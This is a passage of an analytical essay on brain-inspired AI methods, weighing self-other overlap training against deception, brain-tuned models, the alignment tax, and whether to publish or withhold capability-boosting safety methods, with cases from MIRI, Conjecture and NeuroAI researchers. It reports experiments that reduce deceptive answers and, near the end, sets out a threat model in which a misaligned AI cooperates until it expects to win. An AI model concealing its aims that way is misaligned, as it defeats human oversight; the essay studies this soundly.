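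The opposite experiment is more relevant to developers. When the researchers trained models to predict the scans better, the models outperformed other fine-tuned versions in every area of language. They also outperformed the original models, particularly on grammar and meaning. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) likewise reports that training on scans from several people improved a speech model's performance on tests of meaning. The method also needed a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity, which would make this kind of training cheaper.

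Both groups of results fit Byrnes's view that engineers mainly learn from the cortex how to make a system more capable. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-like models will be safer and more trustworthy, but their tests cover only language. A laboratory that adopted brain-tuning because of these results would be adopting a capability method whose effect on alignment is unknown.

### The results side by side

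| Method | Safety effect | Capability effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-other overlap in language models | Deceptive answers fell from 74–100% to 3–17% | MT-Bench about the same in one model, 5% lower in two | Three models and five seeds, but similar stories and no matched control |
| Self-other overlap in simulated agents | Behaviour became close to that of an honest agent | No separate task score | Deception stayed profitable, but the networks and setting were very simple |
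| Self-modelling networks | Simpler networks; no direct test of safety | About the same or slightly lower on images, slightly higher on film reviews | Ten runs per version, but small networks and no comparison with ordinary simplification |
| Image classifiers trained on brain scans | Better resistance to adversarial attacks | Unclear from relative scores | Good controls and several types of attack, but a narrow kind of safety |
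| Language models trained on brain scans | No direct test of safety | Better grammar and understanding of meaning | Shuffled-scan control and over 200 tests, but small models |

None of these methods has a well-measured gain in both alignment and capability. Self-other overlap has the clearest effect on something like alignment, but it mostly reduces performance. Brain-tuned language models have the clearest gain in capability, but these experiments don't show whether they are safer. The label "mainly a capability advance" therefore fits brain-tuning much better than self-other overlap, although neither result is much evidence about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. The largest language model in these experiments had 78 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and most of the other networks were tiny by comparison.

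Some of the missing measurements would take little work. Merlin and Toneva already have a brain-tuned Llama model and a control trained on shuffled scans. Testing both for sycophancy would show whether the gain in language skill comes with any change in how the model responds to users. For self-other overlap, researchers could add the missing control and test all the models on mathematics, coding, and forms of deception that don't involve burglars.

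## Whether and how to publish such methods

AE Studio published its work on self-other overlap for anyone to use. The stakes of that decision were low, because the method doesn't seem to make models more capable. Whether to publish a method with a large negative alignment tax would be a harder decision. The method could reduce risk only if the developers who might build dangerous AI learned of it, but they would then also learn of the capability gain, and so might all their competitors.

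### Five options

The inventors want a high *a* (the chance that those developers use the method for safety) and a low *c* (the time by which it hastens dangerous AI). They could publish everything, including the code and performance results. Anybody could then adopt the method, and its commercial appeal would lead developers to do so, as AE Studio hopes, but *c* would probably be as large as possible.

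Researchers could also publish later, but delay reduces *c* less than one might expect. If a method cuts the cost of training by a tenth, it brings dangerous AI forward by roughly a month, whether developers learn of it today or next year, as long as they learn of it in time to use it. An early gain would matter more if better AI systems were speeding up their own development, because the gain would then compound. Otherwise, delay mainly gives researchers time to test and improve the method, but it leaves developers less time to build on the safety results.

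Sharing the method with a few selected developers could make *a* high, since the inventors could help them use it and ask them to promise not to remove the safety part. But if one of those developers is going to build the first dangerous AI anyway, *c* is as large as with full publication. Some alignment researchers would rather share ideas only with one another, because far more people work on capability than on alignment. That keeps the method more secret, but *a* stays near zero until a developer hears about it. The researchers might also spend years aligning a kind of AI that nobody builds.

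Another option is to publish the safety result without the performance result. This lowers *c*, but it also removes the commercial reason to adopt the method, and a developer who tried the method would soon notice that it lowered training costs. Leaving out the performance result also makes the safety result harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a gain in general capability explains it.

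Finally, the inventors could withhold the method. Both *a* and *c* are then zero, unless the inventors use it to build AI themselves or somebody leaks it. Unlike publishing, withholding can be reversed later.

### Openness and the race to build AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques separately from openness about algorithms and source code. He thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, at least if it didn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. A brain-derived method with a negative alignment tax is both a safety technique and a useful algorithm, so his caveat about spillover matters more here than his general support for openness about safety.

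Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on how soon advanced AI arrives. He was more concerned that it would make the race closer. Developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. If a control method needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished, a developer needs a lead of more than six months to do that work and stay ahead. A developer in a close race would also fall behind if it used a safety method that made its AI a hundred times slower.

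A method with a negative tax avoids the problem of slower AI. Its effect on the leader's ability to pause depends on who already has it. If outside researchers publish a cost saving that no developer knew about, all developers gain about equally and the leader keeps about the same lead. If they give it only to the leader, its lead grows, though a saving of a tenth is worth only about a month. A close race is therefore a serious reason to keep large capability gains secret, but a weak reason to keep small ones secret.

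Bostrom's best argument for openness is that people can deceive themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outsiders can correct this optimism. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making somebody else's product more effective. He adds that this reasoning may not hold for an exceptionally altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders could dilute its focus.

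Openness also tends to make AI systems more alike. If every developer adopted the same published reward design, an undiscovered flaw in it could affect all their systems at once. Bostrom made this point against the hope that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. It applies especially to AE Studio's adoption argument, in which success means everybody uses the method.

### When knowledge helps the wrong people more

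Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether each can use it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

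These factors explain why computer security researchers usually favour disclosure. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are often similarly hard to fix, because they are social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, although the other benefits of publication may outweigh this.

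Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends their framework to careless users, which is the more relevant case here. The attacker corresponds to a developer who adopts a method's capability gain without its safety gain, and the defender to one who adopts both. The same company may play either role, depending on competitive pressure. Because the danger comes from a fault in the technology, researchers can sometimes fix it before they publish. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a text generator that produces offensive writing, which could be held back until somebody has solved the problem. For a method whose two gains can be separated, the equivalent would be to look for a version in which the capability gain depends on the safety gain.

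Publication makes the most difference to people who can use an idea but couldn't have discovered it. A paper's insight is most useful to highly skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Withholding the code of a brain-derived method would therefore do little to slow the leading laboratories, which could write their own code from the paper.

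This kind of protection can be weak. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared mass-produced fake text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. But the students already knew what they were trying to build. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a paper, while very few outside the research community could have had the original insight. Secrecy therefore works better for an unpublished idea than for the code that implements a published one.

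They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This addresses a real problem, since ten teams could each publish because they expect the other nine to do so. But a team that ignores rediscovery altogether will overestimate what withholding its method achieves. If a company has already found the cost saving and nobody else has noticed the safety benefit, withholding the method delays only the safety benefit.

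### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, decided to keep most of its alignment research private. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

One reason was that nobody could predict whether MIRI's work would advance capabilities. MIRI said its insights might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory, and it didn't know which. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits but doesn't make any calculation faster, so its discoverer could publish it without speeding up AI. Probability theory can't recognise pictures of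 cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered the machine learning that can.

The same uncertainty applies to research on social drives. A theory of compassion resembles interval arithmetic if it explains only how to calculate one particular reward, but probability theory if it also explains how innate signals help the brain learn quickly.

MIRI also adopted the policy because its researchers had found themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get feedback and attract funding.

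Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some of the staff left. Funding was less of a problem than MIRI had feared. It received more than $6 million that year and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser.

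This outcome doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, because much open alignment research fails too. But outsiders who haven't seen the work can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, or avoid repeating the mistake. They also can't tell whether secrecy kept AI from advancing faster. In 2024 MIRI turned towards policy and outreach, which it had largely left to others in 2018.

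### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in March 2022, wrote more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could bring AGI sooner. The company reasoned that secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that nobody leaks anything is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that nobody leaks rises to 74%.

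The rules therefore classify every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups about a private one, while employees can discuss a public one with anybody. A new technical project starts as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Anyone who deliberately leaks hazardous information loses their job.

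Readers of the policy pointed out that a secret project becomes harder to open up as more people join it, because every member must agree before it becomes less secret. They also pointed out that a coordinator who has to approve each new contact could delay a project by months just by being busy.

In *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), Conjecture reported that many people had expressed support for its policy, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. It knew of only one that had adopted one privately. Other companies showed no sign of slowing their release of more capable models. One small company's example didn't change the field in that time, but this isn't a fair test of the policy's main purpose, which was to stop Conjecture from adding to the problem.

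Conjecture also judged that most of its work hadn't made meaningful progress on alignment. It decided to publish its non-hazardous research faster and with less polish, so that outsiders could criticise it sooner. It kept its restrictions on hazardous information.

### Laboratories and individual researchers

Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating AI, and has a formal review process for difficult cases. This is close to comparing *a·s* with *c*, where *s* is the amount of safety work the method saves. But a company that sells AI also has commercial reasons to withhold a cheaper training method, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or profit decided a case. They can judge this by whether the company shares the safety benefit with competitors even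 when it loses an advantage by doing so.

Byrnes, who gave feedback on Conjecture's policy, decides what to publish mostly by subject. He has posted his theories about how the steering subsystem produces social drives, and he encourages others to join that work. At least one group of his readers set out to simulate instincts in a toy world. None of the eight research programmes he recommended in 2026 aims to turn the cortex's learning algorithm into better AI.

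Even this approach requires some discussion of the learning subsystem, the sensitive half of the brain. One of the eight programmes is a careful check of Byrnes's claims about neuroscience, including his claims about how the learning subsystem works. He says that if those claims are wrong, people should throw out the rest of the series too. But critics could probably test the broad division between learning and steering without working out an algorithm that engineers could use.

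### When there is still something to decide

Most of the findings behind a brain-derived method are already public. Academic researchers share far more than companies do, and Bostrom describes a push towards even greater openness through free access to journals, publication of raw data, and wider use of preprints (papers released before peer review). Young researchers have especially strong reasons to publish openly, because doing so shows their skill to future employers.

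Suppose a neuroscientist publishes a study of a circuit that makes mice dislike being alone, and an engineer who reads it works out how to give an AI system a similar signal. The engineer can't withdraw the mouse study, but can still withhold the reward function, the settings that make it work and the results on a large model. So the decision about secrecy starts to matter when someone turns the finding into an algorithm, and it is mostly over once they post a preprint.

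Some normal scientific practices make it harder to keep a method private, even before the study begins. In a pre-registered study, researchers record their hypothesis and measurements before they collect data. If the record is public, other people can read that a certain social reward might make training cheaper before the researchers know whether it does. A team that might want to withhold a result therefore needs to decide before it registers the study or hires a student who has to publish to graduate.

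Choices that researchers and funders make before there is anything to publish also affect *c*. Researchers can study a social drive without trying to make training more efficient, and funders can pay for maps of the hypothalamus before maps of the cortex. Neither choice requires secrecy, so colleagues can still check the work.

### Unchecked results and overrated ideas

If nobody outside the team sees a method, mistakes in the safety result are likely to go unnoticed. Readers can spot the flaw in AE Studio's burglar test, and suggest a better test, only because the company published the details. The independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies could provide some of this scrutiny without giving an unpublished method to competitors. But there would be fewer of them than readers of a public paper, and the company would have some control over what they could report.

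Inventors can also overestimate how new their idea is. If Sapient had withheld its Hierarchical Reasoning Model because it thought the idea it took from neuroscience was dangerous, it would have prevented much less than it expected, because engineers already knew about refinement loops. MIRI acknowledged that some of its researchers' fears about capability had turned out on reflection to be "paranoid or silly".

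The opposite mistake can be worse, as when Soviet censors released the mathematics behind the stealth bomber. Inventors who know neuroscience well may know little about how AI companies train models, or the reverse, so they shouldn't rely on their own judgement that a method is safe or unsafe to publish. Before deciding, they could search the literature for the underlying technique as well as its biological name. They could also describe it to a few trusted people who know both fields, as Conjecture requires before it makes private work public.

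### A worked case

Suppose a small research team invents a reward function inspired by human social drives. It makes AI agents less deceptive and reduces the computing needed for training by a tenth. By the earlier estimate for savings in computing, *c* is about 1 month. If the method also saves 5 months of required safety work, *s* is 5 months and the break-even value of *a* is 20%.

Suppose that if the team publishes in full, there is a 40% chance (*a*) that whoever would build dangerous AI uses the method for safety. The expected safety margin then grows by 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1 month. If the team waits six months, independent tests might raise *a* to 45%, but *s* falls from 5 to 4 because developers have less time to build on the results.

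If the team shares the method with three leading developers, suppose there is a 60% chance that one of them would build the first dangerous AI and a 60% chance that this developer uses the method as intended. Then *a* is 36%. The method has no effect if somebody else builds the first dangerous AI, so the expected *c* is 0.6. Publishing only the safety result might give an *a* of 20% and a *c* of 0.3, since fewer developers would try the method.

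The first column of results in the table shows the expected change in the safety margin, in months, under these assumptions. Each of the other results columns shows the same estimate with one assumption changed.

| Option | As described | Others will soon publish the cost saving | Developers can strip out the safety part | Even chance that the safety result is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
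| Test for six months, then publish | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Share with three developers | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Publish only the safety result | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original case, sharing is slightly better than full publication, but the difference is much too small to trust given how uncertain the inputs are. If another team will publish the cost saving well before dangerous AI arrives, *c* is zero under every option. The first team then has no capability secret to protect, so it should give the safety method to as many developers as possible.

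The separable case assumes that *a* falls to 10% under any form of publication, because most developers would keep the saving and drop the concern for honesty. Sharing still does well, but only because the three developers sign a contract to use the whole method and have a 40% chance of keeping to it. If that chance were also 10%, sharing would reduce the expected margin by 0.3 months (0.6 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.6 = −0.3). The team should find out whether it can enforce the contract before it shows anybody the method.

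The last column shows when delay is most useful. If the safety result is false, *s* is zero and publication only speeds up AI. A team that tests first can withhold the method if the result doesn't hold up, so it gains 0.8 months half the time and loses nothing otherwise. This assumes that the tests reliably detect a false result, and that the team is willing to abandon a paper whose cost saving would still impress people.

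None of these changes makes withholding the best choice, but a larger capability gain could. If the method made training ten times cheaper, *c* would be 20 months even with the faster growth in computing. Full publication would then not be worthwhile at any value of *a*, because the method saves only 5 months of safety work. Publishing only the safety result would still leave *c* at about 6 months, so the team should withhold the method unless it learns that others are about to find it.

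## Where neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree

A team will withhold a method that speeds up the development of powerful AI only if its members think faster development is harmful. Many of the scientists most likely to find such a method have publicly asked for money to speed up AI.

### A programme for more capable AI

In October 2022, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and 26 other neuroscientists and AI researchers posted *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, which a journal published the following year. They proposed a large effort to work out the principles of biological intelligence and build them into computers and robots. The group included Jeff Hawkins, Adam Marblestone and the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

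"Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI" argued that AI was weakest at things animals do easily. A program could beat anybody at chess, but no robot could reliably fetch the set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. The paper proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the living animal's, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, guided by recordings and wiring maps of real brains.

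Evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. Zador and colleagues concluded that the step from animal-level to human-level AI would be considerably smaller than the step to animal-level AI. If they are right, building AI that matches animals would bring dangerous AI much closer. They don't discuss whether human-level AI might be dangerous, and they mention ethics only briefly, as something that new training programmes should teach and public funding should support.

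They also describe MICrONS, a project in which a US intelligence research agency paid for a map of part of a mouse's brain, with recordings of its activity, specifically to inspire new AI algorithms. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, expects further maps of the cortex to add little to AI.

### A roadmap for safer AI

Two years later Zador, Marblestone and Andreas Tolias, who had all co-written the 2022 paper, joined Mineault and others in writing the roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Bengio wasn't a co-author, but the roadmap quotes a report on AI safety that he chaired. So the two programmes don't come from rival groups.

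The roadmap's rule is to prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". This is less strict than the rule Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to cautious researchers, and "drastically" is vague. Suppose a method saves 2 months of safety work, hastens dangerous AI by 1.5 months and has a 50% chance of being used for safety. Few people would call a 1.5-month speedup drastic, but the method reduces the expected safety margin by half a month (0.5 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.5).

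The Amaranth Foundation, a charity that funds neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap. The roadmap's summary acknowledges that research combining neuroscience and AI has mostly aimed to improve capability, and presents improving safety without dramatically increasing capability as a promising niche.

How far the new goal changes the work depends partly on definitions. Mineault and colleagues divide technical safety into robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it works as intended). But the 2022 paper had already listed poor robustness among the obstacles to more capable AI. One of its examples is a self-driving car that treats a drifting plastic bag as something it must avoid. A car that recognised the bag would be both safer and more useful, so both descriptions of robustness are correct.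 A laboratory could therefore, in good faith, continue much of its 2022 programme under the heading of safety.

The table sorts the roadmap's eight proposals from least to most likely to also advance capabilities. The ratings are inferences from what each project would produce, not scores from the roadmap.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Likely capability spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study the insides of AI systems as neuroscientists study brains | Low, although understanding a model can help engineers improve it |
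| Sensory systems | Model how brains perceive, and give AI the same resistance to odd inputs | Low to moderate; the effect of brain-guided training on ordinary accuracy is unclear |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer the goals and rewards that guide learning in brains | Low for compassion, high for curiosity |
| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate brains from wiring maps and recordings | Low at first, high if engineers can reuse a partial simulation |
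| Fine-tuning on brain data | Make a model's internal representations more like a person's | Moderate; one aim is to learn from fewer examples |
| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI through stages that resemble evolution, to build in safety guardrails | Moderate to high |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate brains and bodies together in virtual worlds | High |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up existing models of human thought | High; better reasoning is part of the purpose |

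The evolutionary curriculum and the embodied twins are hard to classify because Zador and colleagues had recommended very similar work as a way to make AI more capable. A curriculum that runs from worms to primates might teach a system caution before it becomes powerful, or it might simply be an efficient way to train a powerful system. Researchers could test this by training two agents on the same tasks, one in evolutionary order and one in random order, and measuring both harmful behaviour and skill.

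It may also be hard to fund only the proposals near the top. The Amaranth Foundation recommends pursuing all of them in parallel because progress in one speeds up the others. In its example, better recordings make better digital twins possible, which help researchers design better cognitive architectures. Funders who judge each proposal separately would miss this path from a neutral tool to a capability gain.

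Mineault and colleagues admit that some ways of studying and copying the brain "could potentially increase rather than decrease risks". They are thinking at least partly of human faults, since people wage war and favour their own families and groups, and a faithful copy of the brain would too. Even a copy of an exemplary person would raise hard questions, and an inaccurate copy might behave in ways nobody intended. They therefore want to copy selected properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind. But theory of mind also helps people deceive others, so a system that copies a good human trait could still use it to do harm.

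One of the roadmap's authors explained its premises to neuroscientists in The Transmitter. Some AI researchers want developers to build only tools, not agents that act on their own. The author calls this precaution laudable but expects companies to build agents anyway because automation is profitable. AE Studio starts from much the same premise and prefers methods that raise capability, because those are the ones companies will want. The roadmap's preference makes more sense if companies will pay for safety that doesn't improve their products, or if the law requires them to.

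### What alignment researchers think of spillover

People often assume that alignment researchers regard any capability gain as a harm, and alignment researchers assume this about one another. In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company found nearly all respondents through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

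Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give the exact wording of the two statements about capability:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that, on a five-point scale, about 70% of respondents somewhat or strongly disagreed with the first statement and about 65% with the second. The rest agreed or were neutral.

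The researchers also expected their community to regard capability and alignment as fundamentally incompatible, but most respondents took the opposite view. The same people accurately predicted which research directions the community found promising, so they weren't generally ignorant of their colleagues' views. A vocal minority may have made hostility to capability work seem more common than it was. If so, some researchers may avoid a promising brain-derived method for fear of disapproval that most of their colleagues don't feel.

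Even a very cautious researcher could reject statements as strong as these, so we can learn little more from the answers. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions were unclear. It would be more informative to ask whether researchers would support a project that saved six months of safety work but brought powerful AI forward by two months, and then to vary the numbers.

Berg and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers expect capability research to move so fast that their own work hardly adds to it. That may be true, but responses to the two statements don't include reasons. A respondent could also think that alignment work speeds up capability research substantially but benefits safety more.

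More than 60% of the sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Since about 70% disagreed with the first statement, at least about 30% must have held both views (70 + 60 − 100 = 30). These people wanted AI development as a whole to slow down, but wouldn't forbid alignment research just because it might speed AI up. These views are consistent if they thought the research did more for safety than for capability.

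A reader who had abandoned the survey because it was too long doubted that it had reached the right people, and expected the respondents to be mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents were receiving funding for their alignment work and about 75% had done it for over a year. This answers the charge that they were mostly outsiders, but people who liked AE Studio's approach may still have been more willing to spend 15 minutes on its questionnaire.

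The answers also predate the events of 2026, and views may have changed. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* asked forum readers questions that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had already answered, and promised a later report comparing the two groups. It says that many people its organisers talked to have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands, which is consistent with AE Studio's finding that researchers misjudge one another.

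### Can safety planning wait?

Dileep George has spent his career trying to build AI based on how the cortex works. He co-founded Numenta, where he worked with Hawkins, and then Vicarious, which Google's parent company bought. In an interview, The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), he argued that powerful AI should remain a tool and not become humanity's successor. Byrnes, who wrote him a long reply, says George expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

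George and Byrnes agree about much of the science. Both doubt that LLMs are the right kind of algorithm for AGI and think the key may be a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex. George compares the companies that build LLMs to the makers of airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. He wants to discover the cortical algorithm. Byrnes has organised his career around the danger that someone will discover it before anyone knows how to give an AI built on it good motives. He would like George to work on motives first and then go back to the cortex.

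Byrnes objects to waiting mainly because gradual progress may not give much warning. For most of its development, a new kind of AI will perform worse than existing products, so few people will pay attention to it. By the time they notice it, it may be only a couple of years from becoming dangerous, or it may already be dangerous. He also doubts that it would take as long to learn as a human child does. An AI can read faster than a person, practise in sped-up simulations and combine what many copies learn, so he guesses that it might reach adult competence after months of training.

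Whether a warning is long enough depends on how much work remains. Suppose alignment will take 8 years, dangerous AI is 10 years away, and the warning comes 2 years before it. Researchers who start today will finish with 2 years to spare, while those who wait for the warning will finish 6 years late.

The warning may also be misleading. Byrnes notes that people planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win. A misaligned AI with enough foresight would likewise cooperate until it expected to win, so the danger could grow without causing more trouble. He also doesn't think people could easily keep such systems as tools, because an entrepreneur who let AI agents found and run 100,000 businesses at once would earn far more than rivals who kept making decisions themselves.

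George's position has some merit. Researchers can waste years on the wrong problem when they have no system to test, and the theoretical research that MIRI was most excited about "largely failed". The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 also showed that a visible failure can make a company stop training within weeks. But OpenAI soon resumed, and its agents were already among the most closely watched AI systems in the world, so the incident is weaker evidence of what would happen if the first serious failure came from an obscure design. Even a good argument for postponing safety work wouldn't justify speeding up research on the cortex in the meantime.

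Brain-inspired AGI has become less obscure since then. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced that George had left Google DeepMind to head AGI research at the Astera Institute. Astera will support the work with more than $1 billion over the next decade. George works alongside Doris Tsao, Astera's chief scientist for neuroscience, who signed the 2022 paper. The stated aim is to "accelerate the development of safe, efficient and aligned AGI".

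In its *AGI Program*, written before George arrived, Astera said that some paths to AGI are probably safer than others and that it would consider safety before releasing code or results. This is a form of differential development, but it applies mainly at publication. Byrnes wants researchers to consider the order of discoveries when they choose what to study. Under Astera's approach, an institute that found the cortical algorithm first would have to keep it secret until the work on motives was finished.

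### Facts, values and interests

Several of these disagreements are about facts, though nobody can settle them yet. One is whether advanced AI will need anything more from the brain. Zador and colleagues thought in 2022 that it would need major breakthroughs, and a growing number of researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough. Byrnes also expects LLMs to stall, though he doesn't insist on it. One reader of his reply to George argued that nobody can know in advance, because even a clumsy LLM might be able to invent a better design within a year or two.

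The embodied Turing test could provide some evidence on whether neuroscience drives AI progress. If a company passed the test with an artificial beaver trained without any brain data, the case for neuroscience would be weaker. Brain research would then also be less likely to speed up dangerous AI, so people who consider neuroscience irrelevant to AI have little reason to worry that it will.

When dangerous AI will arrive is also a factual question. Most alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 didn't expect AGI within five years, although they thought their colleagues did. The Amaranth Foundation agrees that it is "justified" to criticize neuroscience for moving far too slowly to affect AI, and wants to speed up the whole field. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years should doubt that this would help, because a brain map that takes ten years to make would come too late for safety work.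 Someone who expects it in 25 years has more reason to start the map, but also more reason to worry about which parts of the brain it will explain first.

Whether faster progress is itself a harm is only partly factual. Forecasters can argue about how much it raises the risk of catastrophe, but people also have to decide how to weigh that risk against the benefits. The 2022 paper looks forward to AI that takes over dangerous and menial jobs, and delay would postpone this. Suppose a method brings advanced AI forward by two months and raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If B is the value of one month of AI's benefits and V is the value of everything extinction would destroy, the method is worthwhile when

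2B > 0.001V

or when V is worth less than 2,000 months of benefits, about 167 years. Somebody who counts only people alive today might put V below that figure. Somebody who gives equal weight to future generations would probably put it far above. The two could agree on every date and probability and still reach opposite decisions, and no experiment on brains or AI would bring them together.

The Amaranth Foundation also argues that even if its plan does little for AI safety, better tools for studying the brain could lead to treatments for neurological disease. It calls this a "default good" scenario. The benefit is real, but the outcome is good by default only if the research doesn't speed up dangerous AI by much.

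Professional interests affect all sides. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* calls for training, computing power and research money for its 27 authors' own field. Thirteen of them declared links to companies, including four to Google DeepMind and two to Meta. A foundation that funds neuroscience concluded that the field needs more funding. AE Studio, which sells alignment research, argues that alignment is a good investment. Byrnes has built his reputation on the safety of brain-like AGI, so he would lose influence if such AGI turned out to be irrelevant or easy to control.

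Knowing whether such interests have changed anyone's conclusions wouldn't show whether those conclusions are true. It helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's own interests. The foundation's remark about the slow pace of neuroscience appears to be one, but it also supports the foundation's request for money to speed the field up. Byrnes goes further against his own interests when he admits how doubtful he is about both of his plans for aligning brain-like AGI.
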